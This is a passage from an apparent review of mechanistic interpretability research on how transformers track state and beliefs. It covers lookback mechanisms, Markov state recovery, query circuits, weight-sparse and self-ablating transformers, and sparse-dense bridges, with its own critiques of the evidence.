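*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses directions as units to explain how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about short stories. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model relies on ordering IDs, which are labels for whether a character, container or drink is the first or second of its kind. Carla is labeled "second character" here, but would be "first character" if the two sentences were swapped.

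The model finds the answer in four steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers carry their own labels.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" carries the labels "second character" and "second container" as well as its own label, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention heads copy their labels to the last token. These match the labels at "coffee", so the last token receives the label "second drink", which it holds in layers 34 to 52.
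4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this label to find "coffee" and copy the word itself.

The third and fourth steps are called lookbacks because a label at a late token directs attention back to a matching label at an earlier token.

To find the directions that carry a label, Prakash and colleagues collected the residual stream at one layer and token from 500 stories. They used singular value decomposition to get the main directions along which these vectors vary. They then trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while still making a patch change the answer in the predicted way. If W is the matrix that projects a vector onto the chosen directions, the patched vector is

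h<sub>new</sub> = W h<sub>other</sub> + (I − W) h<sub>original</sub>

Here, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For example, if W keeps only a vector's first entry, patching (2, 7, 9) into (1, 5, 4) gives (2, 5, 4).

One test used a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drinks are new, so the right answer is "tea". When the researchers patched the last token from this story into the original one in layers 34 to 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the patch must have transferred a position rather than a word. After layer 56, the same patch changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Patching only the directions selected by the mask worked in the same layers as patching the whole vector. This comparison matters because the mask's training rewards the predicted answer, so training could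 have selected directions that steer the model but play little part in normal runs.

The labels take up only a small part of each vector, but the model stores them in many places. Each set of directions belongs to one layer and one token, and the same label appears at the character, the drink, the question and the last token. Patching the labels at the characters and containers did not change the answer, because the later copies all changed together and still matched. The answer changed only when the vectors at the drinks were also frozen.

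Similarly, when the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, patching that sentence alone between layers 24 and 31 doesn't change the answer. Neither does patching the question and answer tokens alone, but patching both does. So even with the right directions, a search that tests one token at a time would find nothing in these layers.

Finding a direction also doesn't identify which components write and read it. Prakash and colleagues compared the label directions with the weights that heads use to compute their queries, and found the closest match among heads in later layers. But this doesn't establish how many heads the model needs. Each container in the stories is also filled only once, so the model never has to replace a label.

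### States and transitions instead of components

Another option is to describe a model by the states it passes through instead of by its components. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested this on small two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a hidden Markov process with four hidden states and six symbols. When the process is in its first state, for example, it stays there 70% of the time and moves to the second state 20% of the time.

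To recover the states, X sorted the model's vectors after the second layer into four clusters and matched each cluster to a hidden state. He then estimated the probability of moving from state i to state j as

T<sub>ij</sub> = N<sub>ij</sub> / N<sub>i</sub>

where N<sub>i</sub> is the number of times the model was in cluster i and N<sub>ij</sub> the number of times cluster j came next. The result is a table of 16 probabilities, however long the sequences are.

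The next table shows how far these probabilities were from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. The three rows differ in how clearly the symbols reveal the hidden state. The first state emits its most common symbol 78% of the time in the easy version, 45% in the medium one and 24% in the hard one.

| Version | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled states | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
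| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy version, the trained model did far better than the shuffled and random controls, but an untrained model did almost as well as the trained one. The last few symbols largely reveal the state, and even an untrained transformer's vectors contain some information about those symbols. Only the medium version gives clear evidence that training created some of the structure. In the hard version, the recovered transitions were no better than random.

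X also replaced the vector at one position with the center of a cluster and checked whether the model then predicted the symbols typical of that state. In the medium version, the distance from the correct predictions fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the right cluster and rose slightly to 0.394 with a wrong one. In the hard version, the choice of cluster made almost no difference. He also tried a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a larger set. This made little difference in the easy version and gave worse transitions in the other two.

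The models were small, and the clustering method was given the number of states. More basically, a correct table of transitions doesn't show how the model computes its states. An ideal model could solve the permutation task by merging blocks of updates. Each position's vector in the last layer would then encode the correct order of the items. Clustering these vectors would give exactly the right transitions, even though the model never computes one order from the previous one. X likewise concludes that his results don't support treating the transformer's full computation as a series of such transitions.

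The number of states can also grow quickly. Five items have 120 possible orders, and each update needs its own set of transitions between them. In the box task, if each of ten objects can be in any of seven boxes or in none, and a box can hold any number of objects, there are over a billion possible arrangements. A list of states is compact only if there are few states or if the model stores parts of the state separately.

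### Circuits for a single prompt

A circuit for a whole task has to include every part that matters for any of the task's texts, so a circuit for a single text, which Wu and Barez call a query circuit, might be smaller. At first, though, their query circuits did worse than a whole-task circuit of the same size. On the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit for the whole task recovered about 65% of the model's performance, while query circuits recovered less than 50% on average.

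This is probably because the gradient estimates used to rank edges are noisy. An edge may score high on one sentence by chance, but averaging over many sentences reduces these errors. The estimates also ignore how edges work in combination. When the search failed on a sentence, Wu and Barez sometimes found a good circuit for that sentence by running the search on a paraphrase.

They therefore ranked the edges separately for the original question and nine paraphrases, built a circuit from each ranking, and kept the one that best matched the model on the original question. To measure the match, they used

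score = 1 − min( |L<sub>model</sub> − L<sub>circuit</sub>| / |L<sub>model</sub> − L<sub>corrupted</sub>|, 1 )

where L is the performance on the question and L<sub>corrupted</sub> is the model's performance on a corrupted version of it. Like the circuit-model distance, this score penalizes circuits that outperform the model, and it always lies between 0 and 1. The circuit that scored 2.15 under the usual formula scores 0 here.

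On multiple-choice exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached an average score of 0.6. Searching on the original question alone required 51.7% of the edges to match that score. The search method can therefore make a circuit look about 40 times larger than necessary, even with the same model, question and units.

Some of this improvement may come from choosing the best of ten attempts, since one could match the model's answer by luck. Wu and Barez compared 500-edge circuits for one sentence and its paraphrases with a circuit for the whole task to look for shared edges. All of the circuits shared 66 edges, far more than we would expect by chance. But the other 434 edges in each circuit were not in all of them, so the full list of edges still depends heavily on the wording used in the search.

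Wu and Barez didn't test query circuits on state updates, but such circuits should help more with the box task than with the permutation task. A circuit for a single box text could leave out the updates that don't affect the box in question. In the permutation task, every update affects the final order, so a model that merges blocks needs all its mergers even for one sequence.

### Single neurons and sparse weights

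Researchers can also divide heads and MLPs into smaller parts. In a few cases, this has identified a handful of neurons, such as the four in Qwen3-1.7B that could switch an answer from "Scar" to "Simba". But those neurons only influence the choice of answer, and a complete circuit must also include everything that supplies their input.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, looked for complete circuits whose nodes are single neurons and channels. A channel is one entry of a vector in the residual stream or in an attention head, and an edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. The team compared ordinary, or dense, models with models they trained at OpenAI to have very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000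 was nonzero.

The models learned to predict Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a chosen limit when all other nodes were replaced with their average values on ordinary code. The sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

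This comparison suggests that smaller units are not enough to make a circuit compact, since both models' circuits consisted of neurons and channels, yet the dense model's were much larger. But part of the gap probably comes from how the edges are counted. The search removes whole nodes rather than single weights, so if 10 channels and 10 neurons remain in a dense model, all 100 weights between them count as edges. In a sparse model, most of these weights are zero, so the same number of nodes can have far fewer edges.

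Two of the tasks come close to state tracking. In the first, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit with 7 nodes and 4 edges:

1. Some channels detect opening brackets.
2. A head in layer 2 averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and the result serves as a measure of depth.
3. A head in layer 4 checks whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets.

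This description predicts specific errors. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list looks shallower than a short flat one. The model did fail on long nested lists, and a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a flat list with two brackets. As described, the circuit counts opening brackets and never subtracts the closed ones, so it doesn't update a state the way the box task requires.

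The circuit is also larger than its description suggests, because the description leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7. One head in layer 3 does nearly the same computation as the head in layer 2, and another copies its result. Gao and colleagues removed this extra contribution and amplified the layer 2 signal to compensate. To check that the two signals were redundant, they replaced the layer 3 signal with a rescaled version of the layer 2 signal. This raised the model's error on ordinary code by only about a sixth as much as deleting the layer 3 signal did. So training for sparse weights did not stop the model from repeating a computation across layers.

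In the second task, the model must remember whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the token that gives its type, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 uses it to find that token and copy the type to the end of the text. This is much like a lookback, with the name in place of an ordering ID. The circuit uses seven attention channels in two heads, but the variable gets its value only once, so this is entity binding without state updates. In another of the 20 tasks, the model completes a line of code that swaps x and y, but it doesn't have to compute their new values.

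Gao and colleagues estimate that their models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for training and use as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers found it difficult to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

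### Training with most parts switched off

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that needs less compute and limits how many neurons and heads are active during training. At each step, the model runs once normally and once with only the k most relevant neurons and heads switched on in each layer, and training uses the errors from both runs. After training, all neurons and heads are switched on, so the result is an ordinary transformer. In the local version, each layer selects its own active neurons and heads. The global version uses a first pass through the network to select them for all layers.

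They trained eight-layer models on simple children's stories and searched them for circuits that do the task with Mary and John. The ordinary model's circuit had 79 edges. The table shows how many edges the circuits had after the new training.

| Active parts (k) | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 70 |
| 4 | 30 | 41 |
| 2 | 54 | 30 |
| 1 | 36 | 38 |

All eight circuits were smaller, but allowing fewer active parts did not always shrink them further. The search also used only one threshold, and the choice of threshold can greatly affect circuit size. The models' perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 13 to 22% higher than the ordinary model's.

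Although their circuits were smaller, the new models were less sparse overall by the measure Ferrao and colleagues used, the L1 norm, which rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. They conclude that circuits can shrink because parts become more specialized, even if the model as a whole doesn't become sparser. But the L1 norm adds up absolute values, so it can rise because some values are larger, even if more of them are close to zero. The evidence for smaller circuits is therefore clearer than the evidence for a loss of sparsity.

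### Do ordinary models work the same way?

Researchers may learn little about ordinary models from a compact circuit in a model trained to have compact circuits, because the training changes the property they want to explain. If a dense model tracks variables with hundreds of overlapping parts, a sparse model that tracks them with two heads might have learned a different method.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives some support to this concern. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models could each be explained individually, but that the same was not true of dense models. One of the main advantages of sparse models therefore doesn't carry over to the models most people use.

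Gao and colleagues reply that sparse and dense models may still share the same basic mechanisms. They found that both kinds of model predict the same tokens poorly, and that their errors are about as similar as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak evidence, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method. The bracket task provides better evidence, because long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, as we would expect if those models average over the text too.

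To try to connect the two kinds of model directly, they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with bridges that translate the vectors of one model into those of the other before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense model's output even when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through. A researcher can then change a single channel in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense one.

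In one experiment, the researchers changed a channel that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. When this change was translated to the dense model, that model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark. In a second experiment, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's answer shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

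These results show that the dense model responds to a direction corresponding to one channel of the sparse model, but not that it computes this direction with as few parts as the sparse model does. A single channel in the sparse model might correspond to the combined output of 20 heads in the dense one, as in the example at the start of this section. Both experiments also used models with only four layers, and neither involved a state update.

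Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on a narrow range of texts, which would take less compute than covering everything a large model can do. Texts with state updates would suit this. A researcher could change the contents of one box in the sparse model, translate the change to the dense model, and check whether the dense model also applies later updates to the new contents.
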